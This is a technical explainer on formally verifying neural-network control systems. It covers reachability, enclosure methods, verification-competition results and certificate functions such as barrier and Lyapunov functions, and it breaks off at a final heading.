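A controller that picks one of five turn commands at each step can produce 5^10 different sequences in ten steps, almost ten million. If a tool follows each sequence separately, its work grows exponentially with the number of steps. With dynamic programming, the work grows only linearly, because two histories that lead to the same state have the same future and can share one stored value. However, this requires a table of all states, which grows exponentially with the dimension. Enclosure methods fall between these two. If an enclosure straddles the boundary between two commands, the tool can split it and either follow both parts separately or merge the results afterwards and accept a looser set.

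### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Some verification problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Schilling and Zimmermann cite work from the 1990s by Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya showing that reachability is undecidable for linear hybrid automata, which switch between modes and have variables that change at constant rates within each mode. They then prove that reachability is also undecidable for neural-network controllers. Both proofs use a very simple computer called the two-counter machine.

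A two-counter machine has two counters that hold whole numbers and a program with numbered lines. Each line can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop the machine. Such a machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and a suitable encoding. Minsky's 1967 textbook on computation contains a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it ever stops. If a control system can simulate the machine, no algorithm can determine in every case whether that system enters a given state.

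In a simple version of the argument for hybrid automata, a variable x stores a counter with value n as 1/2^n. To add one, the automaton halves x by entering a mode in which x falls at rate 1 while a helper variable y rises from zero at rate 1/2. When x reaches zero, y equals half of the old x, and another mode moves this amount back into x. Subtracting one works the same way with y rising at rate 2, and the counter is zero exactly when x = 1. Each line of the program becomes a few modes, during which the other counter's variable stays constant. The automaton enters its "stop" mode if and only if the program stops. Its three variables never leave the range from 0 to 1, but they provide unlimited memory because their precision is unlimited.

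In the construction of Schilling and Zimmermann, the state is the current line p and the two counters. The network computes the machine's next configuration, and the surroundings do nothing except return the network's output as the new state. The network first has to detect which line is active. One way to detect line k is

a = ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

which is 1 if p = k and 0 for every other whole number. If line k adds one to the counter c, the new counter is c + a. If it subtracts one, the new counter is ReLU(c − a), which cannot fall below zero. If it jumps when c is zero, ReLU(a − c) is 1 exactly when the line is active and the counter is zero, and the network uses this number to change p. On all other lines a is 0, so nothing happens. Running the loop then runs the program, and the system enters the state "line = stop" if and only if the program stops.

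Verifying a feedback system over an unbounded horizon is undecidable even for a network with six hidden layers, whole-number weights, three inputs and three outputs, starting from a single state. This system has no disturbance and almost no physics, so a simpler model of the surroundings would not make the general problem solvable. The problem is undecidable because the horizon is unbounded and the numbers can grow without limit, not because of the curse of dimensionality, since the dimension is only three. On a real chip, three 64-bit numbers have at most 2^192 combinations, or about 6 × 10^57, so the answer is computable in principle, but checking every state one by one is impractical.

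The theorems concern an unbounded horizon, but Schilling and Zimmermann show that the question is decidable for a fixed number of steps if the surroundings are affine within each of finitely many modes. A ReLU network and such surroundings each turn a region with flat sides into finitely many regions with flat sides, so a program can compute the exact set after each step and compare it with the failure set. This class of systems includes some cruise control models, but not the contest's model, whose equations contain v².

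Checking one step after another in this way also gives a partial answer for the unbounded horizon. The program eventually finds a violation and halts if the system is unsafe, but it may run forever if the system is safe, so the problem is semi-decidable. A safety engineer wants confirmation that the system is safe, which this method may never provide.

Individual systems can still have proofs that hold for all time. For the braking car, the formula V = d − v²/10 gives one that a reader can check with school algebra. The theorems also permit a sound tool that may answer "unknown", though for some systems it will have to give that answer or never finish.

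### A system with a billion variables

High dimension alone does not make verification impossible. The largest example from Bak and colleagues has one billion state variables. It models a block of material with one heated region along an edge, divided into 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, and each cell's temperature is a state variable. The heated region starts at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest starts at zero. The highest temperature the centre can reach within 20 time units, checked at 1,000 separate moments, is 0.00877. The computation took about 30 hours according to the text, or 13 according to the table of results, on a rented machine with 160 gigabytes of memory.

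The system is affine, meaning its equations have the form dx/dt = Ax + b, where A is a table of fixed numbers and b is a list of constants. With a small change of notation that absorbs b, the state at time t is e^(At) x(0). The matrix e^(At) records how much each starting value contributes to each later value. Because these contributions add up, one matrix per moment describes what happens to every starting state, without a grid. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then checks whether any starting state leads to failure.

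That removes the exponential growth, but the matrix has n² entries. Storing it for a million variables takes 8 terabytes, as much as the grid for the six variables of the cruise problem. Bak and colleagues handle a billion variables by exploiting four kinds of structure.

- **Few uncertain starting values.** In the block, only one number is uncertain, the temperature of the heated region. Doubling it doubles every later temperature, so a single simulation determines the result for the whole range.
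- **Few quantities that matter.** The requirement concerns only the temperature at the centre. Together with the single uncertain value, this shrinks the matrix at each moment from a billion by a billion entries to one number.
- **Sparsity.** A cell exchanges heat only with its six neighbours, so a row of A has about seven nonzero entries instead of a billion. The simulation can then work with a much smaller matrix, which it builds by repeatedly multiplying the starting vector by A.
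- **Symmetry.** Heat flows between two neighbouring cells by the same rule in both directions. The program therefore needs to keep only the last few vectors of that process. Storing all of them would have taken 46 terabytes.

The block is also a favourable case because its billion variables describe one object in fine detail. With 125 million cells the answer is 0.00891, less than 2% from the answer with a billion variables, so most of the added variables change the answer very little.

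In a second, more convincing test, Bak and colleagues copied a 28-variable helicopter model 2.7 million times, for a total of 76 million variables. Eight starting values per helicopter are uncertain, or almost 22 million in all. The requirement limits the average of one variable over all the helicopters, so there is only one output, and the program can run a single simulation with the matrix A transposed, which traces that output back to everything that influences it. The analysis took 79 minutes. The best existing tool they tried ran out of memory beyond 2,212 variables. The helicopters do not affect one another, though, so the test does not cover a fleet that has to avoid collisions.

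The guarantee is also weaker than the proofs described so far. It covers only the moments the program checks, over a finite horizon, and it relies on ordinary rounded arithmetic with a target error of one in a million instead of strict bounds. Bak and colleagues chose this because they considered strict methods infeasible at that scale.

None of their examples contains a neural network, and adding one would break the linearity that the fast method depends on. If a ReLU controller sets the heating, doubling the starting temperature no longer doubles the later ones, because some neurons switch on or off between the two starting temperatures. The closed loop is still affine within one pattern of active neurons, and the fast method applies there. But each control step can divide the set of states among many patterns, and each resulting piece can divide again at the next step.

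## Enclosing every possible trajectory

When a ReLU network controls a system, the exact set of reachable states of the closed loop may split into more pieces at every control step. Most tools therefore carry forward an enclosure of that set instead. Manganaris and colleagues trace this approach, known as set propagation, to researchers who combined existing tools that bound a neural network's output with existing tools, such as Flow*, that enclose the solutions of differential equations.

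### One control step at a time

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the loop for a network that reads the state at regular intervals and holds its command constant in between. In each control step, the tool does the following:

1. It takes the current enclosure and bounds every command the network could give for a state inside it.
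2. It adds the command to the state as an extra variable that does not change during the step.
3. It moves this larger set forward through the physics, which gives an enclosure for every instant of the step and one for its end.
4. It checks these enclosures against the failure set, and starts the next step from the one at the end.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the tool doesn't need the exact set, only bounds on the next state that hold for every state in the current enclosure. If each enclosure contains all the successors of the states in the previous one, the sequence of enclosures contains every trajectory.

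In the cruise control problem, the car's own speed initially ranges from 30 to 30.2, the distance from 79 to 100, and the relative speed from 1.8 to 2.2. The simplest enclosure is a box, which stores one interval per variable. A box doesn't record how the two speeds are related, so it includes starting states that aren't allowed, even before the network runs. For example, it includes an own speed of 30.2 with a relative speed of 2.2, which would put the lead car's speed at 32.4. The lead car's highest allowed starting speed is 32.2.

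### How intervals fail

Losses of this kind compound. Take a system with one state variable, whose controller always pushes against the current deviation:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5·u(t), with u(t) = −x(t)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), so the set of possible states halves in width at every step. Suppose the tool stores only intervals and x starts between −0.5 and 0.5. The command also lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so half the command lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Adding the two intervals gives a range from −0.75 to 0.75, which is 1.5 times as wide as the starting interval instead of half as wide. The range is too wide because the interval calculation doesn't track which command belongs to which state. To reach 0.75, x would have to be 0.5 while the controller issued the command for x = −0.5, which can't happen.

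| Control steps | True width | Width with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |

If failure means that x leaves the range from −2 to 2, the real system never comes close to failing, but the interval method returns "unknown" from the fourth step onward. Feedback makes the problem worse than in an ordinary calculation because the controller works by cancelling deviations, and the intervals do not preserve that cancellation.

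Boxes also fit poorly when a system has more than one variable and its state rotates. Suppose the physics rotates the state by 45 degrees per step. A square of width 1 becomes a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it affects any vehicle that turns.

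### Shapes that keep the correlations

The remedy is to store how the variables depend on each other. A zonotope does this with shared symbols, each standing for an unknown number between −1 and 1. In the example, the tool writes the starting state as x = 0.5ε. The command is u = −0.5ε, with the same ε, so the terms partly cancel and the next state is 0.5ε − 0.25ε = 0.25ε. After ten steps, the computed width is the correct 0.001. A rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so rotation alone causes no wrapping either.

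Zonotopes have flat sides, but nonlinear physics turns them into curved sets. The cruise problem's equations, for instance, contain the square of the speed. If the speed is 30.1 + 0.1ε, its square is 906.01 + 6.02ε + 0.01ε². An ordinary zonotope can't represent the last term, so the tool has to replace it with a range from 0 to 0.01, independent of ε. A polynomial zonotope keeps terms such as ε² and products of different symbols, so it can represent curved sets. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the physics.

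A Taylor model stores each variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For an angle θ between −0.1 and 0.1, sin θ differs from θ − θ³/6 by less than one ten-millionth, so a tool can store that polynomial and a tiny interval. If time is one of the polynomial's variables, the model covers every instant of the step. The error interval has the same defect as any other interval, though, and it grows from step to step. Higher-order polynomials keep it smaller, but the number of terms rises quickly with the number of variables. In the contest of Sasaki and colleagues, the tool JuliaReach used terms up to third or fifth order in time but only linear terms in the state.

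Linear bound propagation is the usual method for large networks. It replaces each nonlinear function in the network with two straight lines, one that never lies above the function and one that never lies below it. Combining these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the input that bracket the output. The example's controller shows how this works, because a ReLU network can compute u = −x as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). For any z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 0.25 and at least αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. Inserting these bounds gives

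(0.75 − 0.5α)·x − 0.125 ≤ x + 0.5u ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)·x + 0.125

so the width after one step is 1 − α/2. Every choice of α is sound, but they are not equally good. With α = 0 the width stays at 1, with α = 0.5 it is 0.75, and with α = 1 it is the exact 0.5. If the tool starts each step from a fresh interval, the width after ten steps is 1, 0.056 or 0.001 respectively. A network has one such α for every neuron that might switch, and the method α-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent, the same kind of search that trains networks. In larger networks, usually no setting makes the bounds exact.

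### Splitting what remains

When the bounds are too loose, a tool can split the problem into parts and bound each one separately. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough for any α. For positive x, ReLU(x) is just x and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the network is linear and its bounds are exact. The network is also linear for negative x, so its bounds are exact there too. Together, the bounds for the two halves have a width of 0.5.

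Branch-and-bound splits the verification problem systematically. The tool first bounds the whole problem and stops if the bounds prove the requirement. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem in two and treats each part in the same way. It can split a range of inputs or a neuron's behavior, with one part for the case where the neuron passes its input on and one for the case where it outputs zero. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out that splitting on a neuron may not tighten the bounds by itself, because linear bound propagation treats each neuron separately. β-CROWN solves this by adding the split's condition, such as "this neuron is on", to the bounds as a penalty term with an adjustable weight.

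The parts are independent, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of them at once. With enough splitting, even plain intervals become accurate. In the example, the interval method with k equal pieces gives a width of 0.5 + 1/k after one step, which is 0.6 for ten pieces instead of 1.5 for one. But the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. With six variables, ten pieces per variable make a million boxes, and the tool has to follow each of them through the whole horizon. This is the curse of dimensionality again, though it may have little effect when a tool needs only a few cuts in a few variables.

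### What four tools could prove in 2026

The contest of Sasaki and colleagues compares four tools, CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax, on 12 problems and the same hardware. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the physics and splits the starting set. immrax replaces the system with a larger one whose variables are the bounds, so a single simulated run gives an enclosure. The problems are small. No controller has more than 12 inputs or 6 outputs, and every network has fewer than a thousand neurons.

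The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof. A dash means the tool reported no result. The immrax times are for controllers that react continuously, which makes the closed loop different.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024 boxes) | unknown | – |
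| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s (640 boxes) | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25 boxes) | 7.6 s | 33 s (225 boxes) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |

The quadrotor, a small drone, must bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Six of its 12 variables describe position and velocity, and each of these starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA, using polynomial zonotopes, verified the requirement over this whole set about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to split the set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could only prove the requirement for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004. Both results could be reported as having "verified the quadrotor", but JuliaReach's proof covers only one part in 10^12 of the original starting set, because the range is 100 times narrower in each of six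 variables.

Nobody has solved the docking problem, although it has only four variables and linear physics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear requirement that the spacecraft's speed stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. The margin for error is also small. In the worst starting state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2% too large overlaps the failure set. JuliaReach did find a proof after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much wider margin.

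A contest problem in which a cart balances a pole shows how a long horizon makes verification harder. The controller acts every fiftieth of a second for ten seconds, so the network runs 500 times. CORA proved the requirement only with each starting range cut to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original set, and CROWN-Reach returned "unknown". The contest report suggests that such frequent control steps loosen the enclosures.

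How a controller was trained can matter more than the choice of verification tool. In the navigation problem, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Two controllers with the same architecture were trained for this task, one by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states and the other on whole sets of states, so that its training took into account how much its output varies across a small region. CORA proved the set-trained controller correct 180 times faster, without the repeated splitting that the other one needed. This is a single pair of networks, but it gives engineers who intend to verify a controller good reason to plan for verification during training.

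Robust training doesn't ensure that a controller meets its requirement. For a double pendulum, three tools found that the controller labeled "more robust" violated its requirement, which was the stricter of the two. The "less robust" controller met its looser requirement, which CROWN-Reach proved in 67 seconds with 225 boxes and JuliaReach in almost 14 minutes with 72. CORA and JuliaReach confirm a violation by running the set propagation from a single starting state, because an ordinary simulation has small numerical errors.

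Progress on these problems is currently slow. The organisers reused the 2025 problems, and the set of verified, falsified and unknown results is essentially unchanged. The main change is speed, as JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40.

### Treating the loop as one network

CROWN-Reach analyses the network with one method and the physics with another, so it has to translate between them at every step. CLIPPER, a tool Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, removes this division by representing all the control steps as a single graph, in which the controller appears once per step with the physics in between. For the cruise problem, the graph contains 50 copies of the network.

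Network verifiers can bound such a graph if every part of it has linear bounds. The physics contains terms that don't come with linear bounds, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER computes upper and lower bounds for each term on a grid over the few variables the term depends on, then encloses these bounds between two linear functions, one above and one below. The slopes of these functions are adjustable, like the α of a neuron.

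CLIPPER first computes a box for each step from the box before it, which is fast but loses correlations. If those boxes don't determine whether the requirement holds, it then bounds the later states by linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves the relationships between variables and between steps. Branch-and-bound can then split the starting set, a neuron or the state at any intermediate step, and CLIPPER estimates from gradients which split will help most. On two of the problems, with 96 pieces, allowing splits at intermediate steps made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, and took 15% to 25% longer.

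Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problem instances from the contest, after converting them to discrete time. CLIPPER solved ten, including every instance that another tool solved, while CORA solved eight and immrax seven. In four of the 12 instances the requirement is false, so "solved" means only that the tool computed a set. CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller on the eight true requirements, of which it proved six and CORA five. The one that CLIPPER proved but CORA did not is attitude control of a rigid body with six state variables. Neither tool could prove the quadrotor or the docking problem.

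CLIPPER was faster than CORA on the cruise problem, taking 0.5 seconds against 60, but slower on navigation. It took 865 seconds against CORA's 265 with the ordinarily trained controller, and 106 against 7 with the robustly trained one. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the likely reason is that CLIPPER outputs its sets as upright boxes while the robot turns, an instance of the wrapping effect.

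These times cannot be compared with those from the contest itself, because discretisation changes the system. CORA verified the quadrotor in continuous time, but no tool verified the discrete version. For a pendulum and for two controllers of a cart on a spring, the contest tools proved requirements in continuous time that are false in discrete time. The discrete model of the cart assumes that the rates of change stay constant for half a second at a time. This multiplies the size of the cart's swing on the spring by √1.25 at every step, or by about 3 over ten steps. The real cart would keep roughly its original swing and pass through the goal region, while the discrete one swings far past it. A proof about the discrete model is therefore valid only for that model.

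### Working from both ends

Errors accumulate with each step, so it may help to compute fewer steps in a row. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (March 2026), Akinwande, Katz and colleagues compute most steps forwards from the starting set and the last few backwards from the failure set or the goal. If the forward and backward results are compatible where they meet, the proof is complete.

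To verify safety, FABRIC computes an enclosure of all states that might enter the failure set within the remaining steps, and checks that this enclosure does not overlap the forward enclosure. To verify that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC looks for a set of states that all arrive in the goal region under every allowed disturbance, and checks that the forward enclosure lies entirely inside that set. Unlike the enclosure used for safety, this set can be too small but not too large. FABRIC finds one by proposing a box and confirming with an ordinary forward calculation that everything in the box reaches the goal.

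The backward steps are harder than the forward ones. A forward calculation starts from a small known set, but a backward calculation has to start from the system's whole operating range, because a network does not run in reverse. FABRIC computes a very loose enclosure from that range, uses it as the new range, and repeats. For the attitude problem, repeating this shrank the enclosure about 200-fold. Because the backward steps take so much computation, FABRIC does at least three quarters of the steps forwards.

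FABRIC's benefit depends on the problem. For a small car model with 50 steps and the largest of three networks, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds to prove both that the car is safe and that it reaches its goal. FABRIC took 409 seconds for safety and 385 for the goal, or 794 in total. Across the three networks, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster at proving both. On the easy cart problem, it was three to five times slower than forward analysis. On the attitude problem, it was 1.7 times faster for safety, but slower for reaching the goal and slower overall. The forward method used in these comparisons is also slow by the standard of later tools. In the CLIPPER tests, with a different network for the same car, it took 3,941 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. A faster forward method could also do FABRIC's forward steps.

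### Networks outside the loop

Tools can handle far larger networks when they analyse the network on its own. The networks in the 2025 contest of Kaulen and colleagues ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, while the docking controller has about 67,000 weights. The largest network in the contest, VGG-16, is an image classifier that takes 150,528 numbers as input. An image classifier is typically required to give the same answer if every pixel changes slightly, so the proof only has to cover a very small set of inputs.

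*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This success rate is weak evidence of how well it handles the largest networks, because almost a third of the problems concern two sentence classifiers with around 4,000 parameters each, and only 18 concern VGG-16.

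SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives a rough measure of how much branch-and-bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation with adjustable slopes, but never splits the problem into subproblems. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting does not explain the whole difference. Violations are evidently easier to find than proofs, and most proofs need more elaborate methods.

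The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner but not vibecheck, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

Verification tools can run out of time even on a network by itself. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark built from image classifiers that were trained to be easy to verify. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for one of the wider networks. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function. The team that proposed a benchmark of image-classifying transformers limited them to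 two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and replaced one of their standard components, so that the tools could handle them.

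## Functions that certify safety for all time

CORA's proof for the quadrotor covers only five seconds. Computing more steps would lengthen that period, but it would still be finite. To cover all future time, one can instead find an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Proving that a set is invariant requires checking only one step from each state in it. A certificate is a function that describes such a set and makes this check possible.

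### An interval the system never leaves

Take a system with one state variable and a disturbance:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t), with w(t) between −1 and 1

The interval from −2 to 2 is invariant, because every x in it satisfies

|0.5x + w| ≤ 0.5·2 + 1 = 2

The next state is therefore also in the interval, and the same inequality applies to it and to every later state. One check is enough because the inequality does not depend on time. If failure means |x| > 2.5, this completes the proof of safety.

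Following the system step by step from x = 0, by contrast, proves safety only for the steps computed. The possible states lie within ±1 after one step, ±1.5 after two, ±1.75 after three, and ±(2 − 2^(1−t)) after t steps. These sets are exact, but each is larger than the one before, so the computation never reaches a point where it could stop and conclude that the system is safe for all time.

The step-by-step method has an advantage when the requirement is tight and the horizon is short. If failure means |x| > 1.8, the system is safe for three steps but not for four. An invariant set can't prove the three-step guarantee, because any invariant set that contains zero also contains failure states.

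### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

With more variables, the invariant set can have a complicated shape, and a function is a convenient way to describe it. A barrier function h is zero or positive on the set and negative outside it. In discrete time it has to meet two conditions:

- h(x) < 0 for every failure state x.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(f(x, u(x), w)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x) for every allowed disturbance w, where α is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

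With α = 1, the second condition requires the set to be invariant. A smaller α is stricter, since h may then decrease by at most the fraction α of its value in one step. In the example, h(x) = 2 − |x| works with α = 0.5, because the next value of h is at least 2 − (0.5|x| + 1) = 0.5·h(x).

The safety value function V also yields a certificate, but V has to solve an equation, while a barrier function only has to satisfy inequalities. Many functions can certify the same system, and a search needs to find only one. For the braking car, V = d − v²/10. The function d − v²/5 is also a valid barrier function, for a policy that brakes at only 2.5 m/s², but it certifies fewer states.

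A Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, proves stability, meaning that the system settles at an equilibrium x*, such as a drone hovering at a fixed point. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives the discrete-time conditions, here with L for the function and g(x) for the next state:

- L(x*) = 0, and L(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- L(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·L(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

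L decreases at every step, like stored energy draining away. With κ = 0.1, less than 1% of its starting value remains after 44 steps. Since L is zero only at the equilibrium, the state must approach the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which this happens.

The second condition also makes every set of the form L(x) < ρ invariant, provided the condition holds throughout that set. A Lyapunov function can therefore prove safety if one of these sets contains the starting states and no failure states. A barrier function does not prove stability. For example, the system x(t+1) = −x(t) never leaves the interval from −2 to 2, but it jumps back and forth forever.

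A persistent disturbance prevents the system from settling exactly. The tutorial's theorem for this case assumes the disturbance adds at most ν to L in each step, so L(next) ≤ (1 − κ)·L(x) + ν. The set where L(x) ≤ ρ is invariant if ν/κ ≤ ρ. In the example, L(x) = |x|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 1, so ρ can be 2, which gives the same interval as before.

### Control barrier functions

These conditions apply to a fixed policy. A control barrier function h requires only that, in every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed action satisfies the inequality. The set of these states is then controlled-invariant, and a safety filter can use h directly by passing every action that satisfies the inequality and replacing the others.

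The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With h = V and the car at 50 metres and 20 m/s, holding the speed for a tenth of a second lowers h from 10 to 8. A filter with α = 0.2 just allows this. With α = 0.1, h must stay at or above 9, so the filter requires braking of about 2.5 m/s². With α = 1, the filter does nothing until the car is about 40 metres away, and then brakes fully. A smaller α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, which helps avoid the chattering that Wabersich and colleagues saw in their switching filter.

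*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the continuous-time version, which limits the rate at which h may fall to α·h. The verifier must confirm that a suitable action exists in every state. Forces and accelerations usually enter the equations of motion linearly, in which case the best action lies at a corner of the allowed range, and the verifier can try only the corners instead of searching the whole range. For the car, the corners are no braking and full braking. The paper's definition does not include a disturbance, so a certificate of this kind assumes that the model predicts the motion exactly.

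### Certificates for random systems

Some disturbances have known probabilities but no useful bound. The certificate for these is a supermartingale, a nonnegative function M of the state whose expected value at the next step is at most its current value. If M is at least 1 on the failure set, the probability that the system ever fails is at most the value of M at the starting state.

Suppose the system stops when it first fails, and let p be the probability that it ever fails. Since M is at least 1 at a failure, failures alone contribute at least p to the average of M. The average cannot rise above its starting value, so p cannot exceed that value.

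Suppose a deviation of size 1 doubles with probability 1/4 and halves with probability 3/4 at each step, and that failure means a size of 10 or more. The expected size after each step is 0.25·2 + 0.75·0.5 = 0.875 times the current size, so M = size/10 is a supermartingale, and the probability of ever failing is at most 10%. The true probability is 1/81, or about 1.2%. A better choice of M would tighten the bound.

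Persistent noise limits what such a certificate can prove. If w in the first example follows a normal distribution instead of staying between −1 and 1, a large enough disturbance eventually occurs, and the system leaves any bounded interval with probability one. A weaker certificate allows the average of M to rise by a small constant c per step. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most M's starting value plus c·T, but this no longer guarantees safety for all time.

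### Training a certificate and checking it

An engineer can write down a certificate for the braking car, but Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues note in *Hyperlyve* (2026) that no universal method exists for finding one for nonlinear systems. Polynomials, a traditional choice, can be too restrictive. One of the paper's test problems is the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y. It settles at zero from every starting state, yet Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

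Recent work therefore often trains a neural network as the certificate, sometimes together with the controller. The usual procedure, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, is a loop:

1. Sample states from the region and train a candidate, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions.
2. Search for a state that violates a condition, for example by following the gradient towards larger violations.
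3. Add the violating states to the data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, run a sound verifier on the whole region. If it finds a violation, go back to step 3. If it proves the conditions everywhere, the certificate is valid.

Violations get harder to find as fewer remain. Yarbrough and colleagues trained certificates for a two-joint robot arm with a neural controller. An early candidate broke the conditions in 545 of the pieces on which the network is linear, and α,β-CROWN found a violation in under three seconds. A later candidate broke them in only one piece, which random sampling could easily have missed, and α,β-CROWN needed 53 minutes to find it.

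For the final check, the tutorial combines the controller, the physics and L into one graph whose output is the change in L over a step, and α,β-CROWN bounds this output as it would bound any network. The verifier only accepts boxes, while the region to certify is the part of the box where L(x) < ρ. Requiring L to fall throughout the box would often reject valid certificates. The tutorial therefore checks that each state in the box meets one of two conditions:

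- L(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the region; or
- the next state is in the box, and L(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·L(x).

This covers every state in the region, so the verifier does not have to reason about trajectories of several steps, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*.

The check used by Yarbrough and colleagues omits the requirement that trajectories stay in the box, although they describe the whole box as certified. In the two-variable system above, with a box from −10 to 10 in each direction, a trajectory that starts at x = 9 and y = 5 leaves the box almost immediately, because x grows at a rate of 36. Other proofs show that this trajectory returns. For a system without such a proof, the check would establish convergence only from sets L(x) < ρ that fit inside the box.

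The equilibrium poses another difficulty. L stops decreasing there, and close to it the decrease is smaller than the verifier's own error, so tools exclude a small neighbourhood. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a box reaching 10⁻⁶ from the equilibrium in each direction, and report exclusions of about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 for competing methods. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead excludes a small set of the form L(x) ≤ c, and proves that every trajectory from the certified region enters this set and stays there. This guarantee is slightly weaker than convergence, but it would usually satisfy an engineer.

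Another weakness of the loop is that training removes violations at individual states, while the verifier has to bound whole boxes of states. A network without violations may still have very loose bounds. Shi and colleagues put the verifier's bounds into the training objective. Gradient methods work on this objective because the bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights. During training, they keep a list of boxes that cover the region and split those that the bounds cannot yet verify. The final check can then start from these boxes.

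### Recent experiments

The table lists the time for the final check, without training. The planar quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

| Work | System | State variables | What the check proved | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Convergence | Volume 2,947, 6 times the best earlier result | 3.6 s |
| Li and colleagues | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Convergence | Volume 306, 330 times the best earlier result | 21 hours |
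| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | One set is invariant | Set where L ≤ 0.2 | 58 hours |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Convergence | 16 times the earlier result | 49 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm | 4 | L falls throughout a box | ±π/8 in each variable | 143 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic, no controller | 10 | L falls throughout a box | 0 to 1 in each variable | about 3 s |

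The times for the two quadrotor results differ by a factor of more than 4,000, although the systems have the same number of variables. Shi and colleagues work in discrete time, where the verifier compares two values of L. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where the verifier must multiply the slopes of L by the rates of change of the state, and linear bounds on products are loose. The controllers, regions and training methods also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to any single cause. In a harder version of the problem, where the controller receives only measurements and must estimate the state, Shi and colleagues needed 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for the earlier method.

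Yarbrough and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty with products by using a ReLU network for L. Their program lists every region where the network is linear. Within each region the slopes of L are constant, so only the physics is nonlinear. Without this decomposition, α,β-CROWN timed out after an hour on the same arm certificate.

The ten-dimensional result is less impressive than it looks because the system is easy to certify. Infection levels in this epidemic model cannot be negative, so when the disease dies out, a suitable weighted sum of them is a Lyapunov function. A good certificate can therefore be almost linear. The trained certificate had only 107 pieces, compared with 10,868 for a three-variable system in the same tests.

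### Is checking easier than finding?

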